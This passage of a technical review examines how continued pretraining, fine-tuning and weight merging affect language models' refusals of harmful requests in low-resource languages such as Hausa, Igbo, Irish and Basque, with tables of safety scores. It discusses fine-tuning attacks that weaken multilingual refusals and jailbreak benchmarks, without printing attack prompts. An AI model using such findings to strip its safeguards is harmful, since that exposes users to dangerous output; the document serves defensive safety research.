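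Translation quality makes the low-resource results hard to interpret. Native speakers reviewed a tenth of each training set and rated 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, against at most 2% in any other language. Irish was also the only language in which fine-tuning didn't sharply raise Gemma-3-1B's compliance. The cause could be the bad translations or something about Irish itself, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Software also introduced errors when it translated the models' answers into English for judging. Reviewers found 91% to 99% of these translations accurate in most languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog.

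A smaller problem affects only Hindi. The first Hindi translations kept too many English words, so the team told Gemini to use everyday Hindi and avoid English. The team didn't do this for the other languages, so some of what looks like an effect of Hindi may come from the difference in style. The study also includes no African language, and Irish is the least-resourced of the nine, so it provides little direct evidence about Hausa or Igbo.

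The judge is least reliable for the smallest models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the same SORRY-Bench judge, which detects compliance, alongside Llama Guard, which detects harmful content. The two agreed less on smaller models, and for Llama-3.2-1B they often showed opposite trends during training. Classifiers can also mistake incoherent answers for harmful ones. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B often replied to harmful prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of those replies as unsafe.

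Confused replies can also inflate a safety score. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a volunteer team gave a small multilingual model harmful requests that mixed two languages in one sentence. A test that only labels replies safe or unsafe would have scored the model 96% safe, but the model refused only 66% of the requests. Most of the other replies were confused, such as answers in the wrong language or translations of the prompt. The nine-language study doesn't count confused replies separately, so some of its apparent refusals, especially in Irish and from Qwen3-0.6B, may be confused replies.

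### Shared safety parameters and different outcomes

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) found that training on harmful data in one language also weakens refusals in others, which seems at first to conflict with the results above. They proposed that safety is stored in parameters that many languages share, and looked for these parameters in Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

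For each language, they scored every weight by how much its change during training affected the model's tendency to give harmful answers in that language, then selected the top 20%. In a Qwen2 model trained in English, the English selection shared 90.5% of its weights with the Italian one, 71.4% with the Chinese, 67.7% with the Bengali and 61.5% with the Arabic. Random selections would share 20%, but weights that changed a lot tend to score highly on any text, so a fairer comparison is the overlap with weights chosen using harmless instructions, which was 36.2%.

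All five languages together shared 45.8% of their selected weights, far more than the less than 1% expected from five random selections. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 36.2% from the harmless comparison, which involves just two selections. The amount of sharing varied widely. In Llama 3.1, the five languages shared 97.9% after English training and 57.0% after Hindi training.

These results don't contradict the nine-language study, because sharing the same weights doesn't mean responding in the same way when they change. Write Δθᵢ for the change in weight i, and gᵢ for the effect of that weight on harmful answers in one language. Poppi and colleagues ranked weights by

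|Δθᵢ · gᵢ|

which ignores whether the effect is positive or negative. The model's behaviour depends, to a first approximation, on the sum with the signs left in:

Σ Δθᵢ · gᵢ

An update can therefore raise compliance in one language and lower it in another, even when both depend on exactly the same weights. Training on harmful answers directly teaches a model to comply, so it's likely to have the same effect in many languages. Harmless training doesn't aim to change compliance, and it can increase or decrease refusals as a side effect.

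The two studies conflict only if "language-agnostic", the term Poppi and colleagues use, means that a safety test in English is enough. Gemma-3-4B is a clear counterexample to that claim. Poppi and colleagues' own data already pointed to the problem, since their Chinese-trained Qwen2 gave more harmful answers in English than in Chinese, although the overlap between the English and Chinese weights was far from complete.

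Later work on the internals of these models also finds that languages partly share the mechanisms behind refusal. *Who Transfers Safety?* looks for single neurons that matter for refusal both in English and in another language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a refusal direction taken from the hidden states for one well-protected language also controls refusal in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds that directions taken from English and Belarusian worked in many languages, but those taken from Bashkir and Tajik, where the model's refusals were already weak, had little effect anywhere.

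The link between safety and language also varies by model family. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) split the hidden states of three models into simpler components and compared those that signal harm with those that identify the language. In the last third of the layers, the two kinds pointed in similar directions in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but not in Gemma 2. Turning off five harm components for Hindi requests led all three models to give fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also switched out of Hindi much more often. This doesn't explain the drift results, in which Qwen3-4B resembled Gemma-3-4B, not Llama. But both studies suggest that a finding from one model family may not apply to another.

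One model adapted by a volunteer kept refusing harmful requests. Poppi and colleagues tested Defne, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned on Turkish instructions, and found harmful answers to 2.9% of requests in Turkish and 0.9% in English, compared with 1.3% in English for the original Llama. They give no Turkish figure for the original, and they counted an answer as harmful only when two automatic judges agreed, which keeps the rates low. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, reported many unsafe answers from models tuned on harmless data in Newari, a language of Nepal, but their tables don't include any model before tuning, so they don't show how much the tuning changed.

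## Continued pretraining in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo

Training a chat model on raw text in a new language can also weaken its refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained two English-centred chat models on web text in five languages and measured their safety in English before and after. The smaller model's average score fell from 0.851 to 0.797, and the larger one's from 0.821 to 0.737. Freezing half the columns in most weight matrices prevented almost all the loss in the smaller model and about four-fifths of it in the larger one. The team didn't test refusal in any of the five new languages.

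### Safety in English before and after

The team adapted the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Common Crawl supplied over 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining text, and English is 840 times as common in Common Crawl as Nepali, the best represented of the five languages. For each language, the team trained a separate copy of each model on 200 million tokens of web text, mostly using a single GPU.

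The safety score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. It is the average of six English tests that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for Tülu 3. Five of them (HarmBench, WildGuardTest, WildJailbreakTest, Do Anything Now and JailbreakTrigger) mainly check whether a model refuses harmful requests, many of them worded to get around refusals. The sixth, XSTest, mixes 200 unsafe requests with 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Yamaguchi and colleagues report only the average, so a fall in the score could come from more harmful answers, more refusals of harmless requests, or both.

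The table gives averages over the five languages. IFEval tests instruction following by checking whether answers meet precise requirements, such as a set length. Translation scores run from 0 to 100. AdaLoRA is a form of LoRA that shifts its small number of trainable parameters to the matrices where they help most. GMT updates only the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the new text. The methods in the last two rows freeze half the columns of the weight matrices. The first chooses the columns at random, and the second uses the team's own method, Source-Shielded Updates.

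| Training | English safety, 7B / 13B | Instruction following, 7B / 13B | Translation into the new language, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 / 0.821 | 0.675 / 0.763 | 20.1 |
| All weights | 0.797 / 0.737 | 0.456 / 0.448 | 30.7 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.824 / 0.799 | 0.669 / 0.719 | 19.9 |
| GMT | 0.795 / 0.755 | 0.528 / 0.497 | 30.9 |
| Random columns frozen | 0.835 / 0.783 | 0.608 / 0.630 | 30.2 |
| Source-Shielded Updates | 0.850 / 0.805 | 0.669 / 0.730 | 31.0 |

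The fall from 0.851 to 0.797 means that the average failure rate rose from 14.9% to 20.3%, an increase of more than a third. Failures rose by almost half in the 13B model, so its larger size did not protect it.

Instruction following fell much further under full training, by a third in the 7B model and two-fifths in the 13B. In Kim and colleagues' noise experiment, by contrast, refusal broke down before general usefulness. Training on raw text may especially weaken instruction following because the text contains so few instructions.

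The safety scores may also overstate how safe the adapted models are. These models sometimes mix the new language into their answers to English questions, and a judge could easily mark a muddled answer to a harmful request as safe. When the team asked one Igbo-trained model in English how to look after a wooden table, it replied in a mixture of English and Igbo. Models trained with GMT mixed languages in 16.9% of their answers to ordinary English questions, compared with 1.0% for models trained with Source-Shielded Updates.

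The 7B results fit this suspicion. After full training, the Igbo model followed instructions worst (0.369) but had the highest safety score (0.816), while the Nepali model followed them best (0.520) and had the lowest safety score (0.770). The 13B results don't, because the Hausa model followed instructions poorly (0.405) and was also by far the least safe (0.657).

The AdaLoRA results show that a model can lose safety without learning the language. At 7B, AdaLoRA kept instruction following almost intact and made translation slightly worse, yet safety fell half as much as it did with full training. People adapting a model can't assume that an update left its refusals intact just because it barely changed the model's Igbo. The team tested AdaLoRA at only one setting, with a rank of 8 and the same learning rate as full training, so a stronger setting might have taught the models more.

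The results also differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Each cell below gives the English safety score after full training, AdaLoRA and Source-Shielded Updates, in that order.

| Training language | 7B (0.851 before) | 13B (0.821 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 0.770 / 0.842 / 0.842 | 0.745 / 0.816 / 0.809 |
| Kyrgyz | 0.791 / 0.829 / 0.846 | 0.710 / 0.805 / 0.789 |
| Amharic | 0.800 / 0.836 / 0.855 | 0.792 / 0.815 / 0.819 |
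| Hausa | 0.807 / 0.806 / 0.856 | 0.657 / 0.759 / 0.797 |
| Igbo | 0.816 / 0.805 / 0.851 | 0.782 / 0.799 / 0.813 |

Full training in Hausa nearly doubled the 13B model's failure rate, from 17.9% to 34.3%. At 7B, training in Igbo reduced safety the least, which may help explain why the same group's Igbo version of Olmo 3 lost less than one percentage point of safety. The loss might have been larger in Nepali or Hausa.

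Yamaguchi and colleagues' method has a higher average safety score than every alternative, but its lead is less consistent than they report. At 13B, AdaLoRA scored higher in Nepali and Kyrgyz, and AdaLoRA's average would have been slightly higher without Hausa. Each safety score comes from a single evaluation run, so gaps of less than a point are weak evidence that one method is safer than another.

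### How Source-Shielded Updates works

The method picks out the weights that the original model seems to rely on most, then trains the others. It has four steps:

1. Run 500 samples of English instruction data through the original model and record the inputs that reach each weight matrix.
2. Score each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared input values, so it's large for inputs that are often strongly active.
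3. Add up the scores in each column and freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals.
4. Train the remaining weights on raw text in the new language.

In symbols, the score of the weight in row i and column j, and the total for column j, are

sᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖

Sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢⱼ

For example, a matrix might have rows [0.5, 0.1] and [0.2, 0.4] and inputs with norms 2 and 1. The weights in the first column score 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, for a total of 1.4. Those in the second score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, for a total of 0.5. The method freezes the first column because its total is higher, so training can change only the weights in the second.

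The choice of column depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If the norms were 1 and 2 instead, the totals would be 0.7 and 1.0, and the method would freeze the second column. A rule based only on the size of the weights would freeze the first column in both cases. On the 7B model, that rule gave an average safety score of 0.822, worse than the 0.835 from freezing columns at random.

Yamaguchi and colleagues explain that freezing a column leaves one of the matrix's outputs unchanged, but this doesn't follow from their own layout. In the example, the first output is

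y₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.1x₂

and it still changes when training alters the 0.1. What stays fixed is the effect of the input x₁ on every output. Even that protection is partial, since x₁ comes from earlier layers that are also changing.

Freezing columns worked better than the alternatives in a test on Igbo. It gave an instruction-following score of 0.670, compared with 0.548 for freezing the top half of the rows and 0.457 for freezing the highest-scoring individual weights. Safety scores varied much less, at 0.851, 0.846 and 0.829 respectively.

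The earlier approximation for the loss of refusal helps explain why freezing can protect safety at all. If b is 0 for a frozen weight and 1 for any other, one training step changes the model's error on its old safety examples by about

ΔL_safe ≈ −η Σ b · g_safe · g_new

where the sum runs over all the weights. Freezing a weight removes its term from the sum. The method never calculates either gradient, so it relies on important weights for general chat also being important for refusal.

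Random freezing also removes half of the terms, and it prevented about 70% of the safety loss at 7B and 55% at 13B. The scoring step raised those figures to 98% and 81%. Developers who find scoring too complicated could still get much of the benefit by freezing columns at random, though the model would lose more of its ability to follow instructions.

The scoring data don't have to come from the upstream developer. Replacing OLMo 2's own data with Alpaca, a public instruction set, changed the Igbo model's safety score from 0.851 to 0.849. Using only 128 of the original samples gave 0.852. Alpaca wasn't designed to teach refusal, so the method doesn't seem to need examples of refusals to preserve a model's ability to refuse.

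### What the models gained and gave up

On average, protecting English did little to limit gains in the new languages. With Source-Shielded Updates, the 7B model's accuracy on reading questions rose from 33.4% to 40.3%, slightly above the 39.3% from full training. The 13B model's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 48.6%, slightly below full training's 49.2%, and its translation score rose from 22.4 to 34.1.

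Results for individual languages varied more. Full training cut the 7B model's accuracy on Nepali reading questions from 38.2% to 36.0%, while Source-Shielded Updates raised it to 40.1%. In Hausa, full training did better, at 46.0% against 43.9%. The model remained very weak in Amharic under either method. Its best reading accuracy was 31.6%, on a test where guessing gives 25%, and its translation score with Source-Shielded Updates was only 9.0.

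Source-Shielded Updates also didn't fully preserve the model's English performance. In a comparison with GPT-4 on open-ended questions, the original 7B model's answers won 32.6% of the time, compared with 27.0% after Source-Shielded Updates and 10.4% after full training.

Developers can shift the balance by freezing more or fewer columns. In tests on Igbo with up to 87.5% of columns frozen, English abilities and safety generally improved as more were frozen, while performance in Igbo declined. The paper recommends freezing about 60% or more when the original abilities matter most and 40% or less when the new language matters most.

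### Refusal in the new languages

All six safety tests are in English, so a score of 0.850 doesn't show whether the adapted model refuses harmful requests in Hausa or Igbo, the languages its users will presumably write in.

Source-Shielded Updates could make a model more dangerous in Hausa even if it preserved all of the model's English refusals. The 7B model's score for translating Hausa into English, a fair measure of how well it understands the language, rose from 27.9 to 49.7. Several chat models of similar or larger size refused almost nothing in Yoruba before any adaptation. If OLMo 2 also refused almost nothing in Hausa, the adapted model would understand many more harmful requests and be no more likely to refuse them.

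English refusals could plausibly start to work in Hausa as the model's Hausa improves, because languages share some of the mechanisms behind refusal. But when Shen and colleagues gave safety training to a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages didn't shrink. *LSR* (2026), a refusal benchmark for West African languages, cites a study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

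Researchers could determine which possibility is right by testing the original and adapted OLMo 2 models on the same Hausa requests and having native speakers score comprehension separately.

### Mixing in English and general text

A simpler and more common way to limit forgetting is to mix English or other general text into the training data. Researchers call this replay when the text resembles what the model saw in its original training. Yamaguchi and colleagues regard it as a separate technique that could be combined with theirs. They left it out of their comparison, so their results don't show whether freezing columns protects safety better than adding some English would.

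In theory, general text is an indirect way to protect refusal. If a share ρ of each training batch is general text, one step changes the safety error by about

ΔL_safe ≈ −η [(1 − ρ) g_safe · g_new + ρ g_safe · g_gen]

where g_gen is the gradient on the general text. The first term is smaller than before, but an adapter who keeps all the Hausa text and simply adds English will train for more steps, so its total effect over the run stays roughly the same. Most of the protection must then come from the second term, which helps only if learning the general text also favours refusal. News articles and encyclopaedia entries contain few refusals, so that effect could be weak. Mixing in actual safety examples would be more direct.

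The evidence that replay preserves ability is better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pre-training for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) found that leaving out English hardly affected how well a model predicted held-out text but badly damaged its skills in the target language. Without English, the model soon became worse at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and its accuracy on ordinary tasks dropped later. Someone adapting a model who tracked only how well it predicted text would therefore miss the problem. English text can be worth including even when the goal is only to improve the model's Hausa.

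Elhady and colleagues link the damage to a large shift in the model's weights. They propose two ways to manage with less English: changing the data mixture during training, and keeping a running average of the weights to smooth out the changes. Their abstract reports effects on prediction and ability but no measurement of refusal.

### Replay at a larger scale in Jais 3

*Jais 3*, which covers models from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, describes continued pretraining on 201.5 billion tokens, about a thousand times as many as were used to adapt each OLMo 2 model. Three quarters of the tokens came from new, mostly Arabic sources. The rest was replay from the later stages of K2 Horizon's own pretraining, including English web text, worked reasoning and records of the model using tools. Because the new sources also contained some English, about a third of all the tokens were English or replay.

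The developers tried mixtures with 10%, 25% and 50% replay and chose 25% as the best balance between learning Arabic and keeping existing abilities. They trained every weight. About 3% of the text was Arabic instruction data in chat format, included to keep the model's chat behaviour in use. They then lowered the learning rate during a short final phase on 3.47 billion tokens of selected text, again with 25% replay.

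Few adapters could gather enough text to copy this. Even for Arabic, natural web text and literature supplied only 19% of the tokens, and the developers filled much of the gap with translated and synthetic text. The replay portion alone was 50.4 billion tokens, about 250 times the Igbo text in the OLMo 2 experiment. The proportions are easier to copy, since an adapter with 200 million tokens of Igbo would need only about 67 million tokens of general text for the same ratio.

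After continued pretraining, the developers fine-tuned the models on another 40.8 billion tokens, a quarter of them replay. Safety examples made up about 1.2% of the training examples, compared with 5% in Olmo 3, and almost a third of the 1.2% were questions about the model's own name and maker. The developers built one safety set from 1,761 prompts on Islamic and Emirati topics that an earlier Jais model had answered unsafely or inaccurately. They generated twelve variants of each prompt, some harmful and some harmless, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse the whole topic.

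Generating refusals automatically proved difficult. When a single judge model reviewed the responses to these prompts, it approved only 38.9% and flagged more than 10,000 factual errors. The developers then required two judge models from different families to approve every response. After fine-tuning, a short round of preference training reduced repetitive loops. Reinforcement learning came last and targeted skills such as mathematics, code and Arabic grammar.

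The finished 7B model refused 92.4% of 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts written by native speakers and 96.0% of the HarmBench requests in English. These are good results, but *Jais 3* gives no matching scores for K2 Horizon, so they don't show whether adaptation raised or lowered safety. The omission is more surprising because *Jais 3* cites earlier evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Upadhayay and Behzadan's Newari results also lack a comparison with the model before adaptation.

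The developers compared the models with K2 Horizon on tasks that require planning and using tools. Across the models with up to 36 billion parameters, 21 of 38 scores rose, 9 stayed about the same and 8 fell. The 7B model lost 9.5 percentage points on a test of fixing real software bugs, then recovered 7.9 of them through reinforcement learning. Replay at 25% thus didn't prevent all forgetting, even though the replayed text included examples of tool use. Replay may have protected refusal less well, since the developers don't list refusals among the contents of the replayed text.

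Comparing the finished models' safety scores with K2 Horizon's wouldn't isolate the effect of continued pretraining, because the later safety examples may have repaired some of the damage. The developers have released the weights from each stage, so other researchers can separate the two effects by running the same Arabic and English tests on K2 Horizon and on the weights saved after continued pretraining and after fine-tuning.

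## Recovering chat behaviour and safety by combining weights

Source-Shielded Updates limits the damage while a model learns a new language. Developers can also repair the model afterwards by adding or averaging the weights of related models. In a test in Basque, combining weights this way raised the share of harmful requests that a model handled safely from 7% to 55%, compared with 94% for the same model in English. Most other studies of the technique measured something other than refusal, which makes their safety results hard to interpret.

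### The chat vector

Upstream developers often publish both a base model and the chat model they made from it. Subtracting the base weights from the chat weights gives the chat vector, which contains everything that instruction tuning and safety fine-tuning changed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, proposed training the base model on raw text in the target language and then adding this vector:

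adapted chat = adapted base + chat − base

The sum applies to each weight separately. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.3 in the chat model, and 0.8 in the base model after training on Hausa. The combined model's weight is then 0.8 + 1.3 − 1.0 = 1.1. This step needs no instruction data in Hausa and no further training.

The same formula can be rearranged:

adapted chat = chat + (adapted base − base)

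So the method gives the original chat model plus whatever the base model changed in order to learn Hausa. If d is that change, the effect on the model's error on its old safety examples is roughly

ΔL_safe ≈ g_safe · d

with the gradient taken at the original chat model. Nothing in the method keeps this product small. It may still do less harm than training the chat model directly. A chat model usually predicts raw web text worse than its base model does, so training it on such text partly rewards undoing the chat tuning. The base model has no chat tuning to undo.

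The method assumes that the language and safety changes don't interfere with each other. Adding weights doesn't guarantee this, because a network multiplies weights across its layers. For example, a signal of 1.0 might pass through two weights, both 1.0. Chat training raises the first weight to 1.3, which on its own would add 0.3 to the output. Hausa training lowers the second to 0.8, which on its own would subtract 0.2. If the effects added up, the output would be 1.1, but it is 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. The gap is small here, but it grows with the size of the changes.

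The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that combining weights this way relies on the models sharing the same pretrained starting point, so a chat vector from Llama would not help someone adapting Qwen. Tokens added for the new language also have no counterpart in the original chat model, and Huang and colleagues left out the token vectors when the vocabularies differed.

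Some evidence suggests that separate weight changes can be combined in African languages. *DeltaMerge-LowRes* (Ha Xuan, Le and Tran-Truong, 2026) merged a language change with a task change in four of these languages, using a rule that trims the changes and resolves conflicts in their direction. The merged models beat the task change alone at summarisation in three of the four. However, summarising is very different from refusing harmful requests, so this result may not carry over to safety training.

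### Safety tests in Chinese and Basque

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text. They then gave several versions of the model 1,400 Chinese prompts, 200 in each of seven categories such as insults, crime and privacy, and had GPT-3.5 judge the answers. They also tested Chinese-LLaMA, which another group had adapted. The unsafe rates below are averages over the seven categories.

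| Starting model | Added after training on Chinese text | Unsafe answers | Answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | Instruction tuning | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2 base | Chat vector | 6.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 2 base | Instruction tuning and chat vector | 3.4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 chat | Instruction tuning | 7.9% | 99.9% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Instruction tuning | 1.7% | 100% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Chat vector | 0.7% | 20.9% |
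| Chinese-LLaMA | Half-strength chat vector | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Instruction tuning and half-strength chat vector | 0.4% | 100% |

The chat vector clearly improved the instruction-tuned Llama 2 base model, cutting unsafe answers from 21.4% to 3.4%. Its advantage over starting from the chat model is less certain, because the difference between 6.1% and 7.9% is about 24 answers in 1,400, and only one of the two versions had instruction tuning.

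Chinese-LLaMA with the full chat vector gave only 0.7% unsafe answers, but it answered in Chinese only about a fifth of the time and often switched to English. Halving the vector fixed the language but raised unsafe answers to 16.2%. Tuning the strength of a merge until the model speaks the right language may therefore remove its refusals without anyone noticing. Instruction tuning in Chinese before adding the half-strength vector avoided the problem, although the instruction-tuned model was already fairly safe.

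In *DIPLomA*, Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025) tested refusal more directly. They added Llama 3.1's chat vector to a Llama 3.1 8B base model that had been trained further on a Basque corpus of 531 million words. Native speakers judged the resulting model's answers to 100 harmful requests in Basque, while GPT-4o judged the English answers. For comparison, they also tuned two models on 261,000 machine-translated Basque instructions mixed with some English ones.

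| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Followed instructions in Basque | Safe answers in Basque | Safe answers in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 15% | 7% | 94% |
| Chat model tuned on translated instructions | 45% | 23% | 90% |
| Basque base model tuned on translated instructions | 42% | 5% | 15% |
| Basque base model plus chat vector | 69% | 55% | 94% |

The merged model received no safety training in Basque, so its refusals must have come from Llama's original safety training, which had almost no effect in Basque until the model learned the language better. The share of answers in good Basque also rose, from 37% to 79%, so gibberish can't explain the gain in refusals. This result is encouraging for Hausa and Igbo, though nobody has checked whether refusals learned in English carry over to those languages as a model gets better at them.

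Recovering the original safety training greatly improved safety, but the merged model still gave unsafe answers to 45 of the 100 Basque requests, compared with 6 in English. GPT-4o rated 62% of the Basque answers safe, while the native speakers rated 55% safe, so someone adapting a model who relies on an automatic judge might underestimate the problem. The team also reports safety gains in Welsh and Swahili, but only GPT-4o rated those answers.

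Tuning a base model on ordinary instruction data can improve instruction following without making the model safe. The Basque base model tuned on translated instructions followed Basque instructions nearly three times as often as the original chat model, but it was unsafe in both languages.

### ElChat

ElChat, an earlier method from Yamaguchi and colleagues, works without a base model. It has three steps:

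1. Add 10,000 target-language tokens to the chat model's vocabulary and train it on 500 million tokens of raw text. Only the token vectors, the output layer, and the top two and bottom two layers of the network change.
2. Interpolate between the trained layers and the original ones.
3. Copy back the original weights for the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

The interpolation follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but a straight-line average gave similar results and is easier to follow:

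merged = (1 − α) × original chat + α × adapted chat

The team set α, the weight given to the trained model in the average, to 0.7 in the outermost layers and 0.5 in the layers just inside them. If a weight was 1.3 in the original chat model and 0.9 after language training, an α of 0.7 gives 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.02. Averaging undoes part of the language training to recover some of the chat behaviour.

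In English, ElChat recovered almost half the instruction-following ability that Qwen2.5 7B had lost in training, and about a third of what Llama 3.1 8B had lost. Without the copied special tokens, Llama scored 8 points lower on instruction following and 21 points lower on school mathematics. These tokens belong to the chat template in which the model learned to refuse, so restoring them might help refusal too, but the study doesn't test this.

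To measure safety, the team ran three tests translated into Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. TruthfulQA tests whether a model picks the true answer to questions that invite common misconceptions. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate test whether it assigns higher probability to benign sentences than to hateful ones. The table shows scores averaged across the seven languages, and higher is better. "Plain adaptation" means vocabulary expansion and training on raw text, with no merging.

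| Model and test | Original chat | Plain adaptation | Chat vector | ElChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 36% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5, ToxiGen | 9% | 20% | 22% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5, ImplicitHate | 9% | 18% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1, TruthfulQA | 36% | 22% | 25% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, ToxiGen | 9% | 20% | 19% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1, ImplicitHate | 9% | 19% | 16% | 13% |

Adaptation seems to have made the models safer in 16 of 18 comparisons with the original. Both exceptions are on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1, where the chat vector scored 11 points below the original and plain adaptation scored 14 below. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ElChat is the more robust method because its average never falls below the original's. Its results vary more in single languages. On TruthfulQA, ElChat's version of Llama rose from 40% to 65% in Telugu and fell from 46% to 15% in Gujarati.

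### Why these tests don't measure refusal

None of the three tests includes a request for help with something harmful. A model's answers to questions about nutrition myths don't show whether it would refuse to explain how to make a bomb.

Some of the TruthfulQA scores are also too extreme to reflect truthfulness. When the team trained Llama 3.1 on raw text without adding tokens, it scored 0% in Amharic and Tamil but 94% in Sinhala. It seems more likely that the model favoured one kind of answer whatever the question.

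ToxiGen and ImplicitHate have a different problem. A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each token:

P(sentence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × …

This score also depends on sentence length, spelling, translation quality and how well the model knows the language. Plain adaptation roughly doubled the scores although it includes no safety training, and interpolating back towards the safety-trained original lowered them. A measure of refusal would probably have fallen after adaptation and risen after interpolation. The gains may therefore show mainly that the models learned better Amharic or Telugu. Even a model that assigns a low probability to a hateful sentence in ordinary text may write one when a user asks for it.

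### How much to merge

Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, describe a fuller process that they ran at Microsoft for Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and Māori. They gave Gemma 3 base models continued pretraining and then instruction tuning in each language. They combined the resulting expert with the original models:

merged = base + a(chat − base) + b(expert − base)

For Chichewa they set a to 0.4 and b to 0.6. Because these add up to 1, the base weights cancel out:

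merged = 0.4 × chat + 0.6 × expert

The merge therefore averages two chat models, much as ElChat's interpolation does, rather than adding a full-strength chat vector. The weight of 0.6 was chosen because it gave the best average ability across Chichewa and English. The Chinese result with a half-strength chat vector suggests that the choice of weight should also take safety into account.

Merging repaired much of the damage in English. The 4-billion-parameter Chichewa expert scored 42.5% on ToxiGen, down from 81.5% for the original Gemma, and merging brought the score back up to 77.6%. On a test of toxic text, where lower is better, the original scored 0.35, the expert 4.79 and the merged model 1.44, which is still about four times the original's score. The 12-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern.

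All of these bias and toxicity tests were in English, not Chichewa. Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that merging is "unlikely to guarantee robust multilingual safety on its own" and call for safety data and guard models for individual languages.

A merge that works on one model can fail on a larger one. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens of Cantonese and Hong Kong-related text, then added chat vectors. On a test of Cantonese and Hong Kong knowledge, the merged 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.18% higher than Qwen's own chat model, while the 30-billion-parameter one scored 2.55% lower. The larger model's deficit was mostly on English questions, where about 4% of its answers did not end properly. It had also gained less from the Cantonese training, so it had a smaller improvement to offset any damage from merging.

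These scores measure knowledge, not safety, but another of Cheng and colleagues' findings may matter for refusal. In a worked example, the merged 8B model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as Qwen's chat model did, even though its base had trained on Cantonese. The chat vector carried over the original model's tendencies along with its abilities, and it probably carries over gaps in safety training too. If the upstream developer never trained the model to handle a harm specific to Hong Kong or northern Nigeria, adding the vector won't fill that gap.

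Adapters who need a weaker merge could shrink the language change instead of the chat vector. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, did this for Galician, Swahili and Urdu:

adapted chat = chat + 0.7(adapted base − base)

With the weights from the Hausa example, this gives 1.3 + 0.7 × (0.8 − 1.0) = 1.16. A half-strength chat vector would give 0.8 + 0.5 × (1.3 − 1.0) = 0.95, much further from the original chat model's 1.3. Keeping the chat weights at full strength seems likely to preserve more refusals but make the model somewhat worse in the new language. This is a guess, because Owodunni and Kumar tested reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge but not safety.

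### Merging only the layers that drift

SafeMERGE, from Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, leaves most of the decision to a test on each layer. It's designed for models fine-tuned with LoRA. For each layer, the method subtracts the base weights from the chat weights to get V, which is that layer's part of the chat vector. It then measures how well the fine-tuning update ΔW lines up with V:

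C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

The matrix C projects the update onto the directions in which chat training changed the layer. A ρ near 1 means that the update stays close to those directions, and a low ρ means that it has drifted away. If ρ falls below a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.8, the method mixes in an update from a second LoRA module trained on harmful prompts with safe answers:

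ΔW_merged = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

Layers above the threshold keep their fine-tuning unchanged. The safety module needs at most 2,500 examples and can be reused for other tasks on the same model.

In Llama 3.1 8B, training on school mathematics raised the rate of harmful answers on one test from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers, cut the rate to 8.8% and left mathematics accuracy at about 78%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the training raised the rate from 14.2% to 22.1%, and SafeMERGE lowered it to 10.1%. Another method, which merges every layer with the original chat model, left Qwen's rate at 17.7% and reduced its mathematics accuracy from 77.0% to 65.7%. Selecting which layers to merge therefore seems worthwhile.

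However, the repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the originals had before any fine-tuning, so part of the benefit must come from the new safety examples rather than from recovering old behaviour. Simply mixing safety examples into the mathematics data also worked well, reducing the rate of harmful answers to 12.5% in both models.

Djuhera and colleagues tested SafeMERGE on mathematics, medicine and telecommunications, but not on new languages. Learning Igbo from raw text may change a model much more than learning to solve school mathematics problems. If most layers fell below the threshold, SafeMERGE would merge nearly the whole model, which could lose much of its Igbo. An adapter might also need safety examples in Igbo, which are scarce.

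### When the base model isn't public

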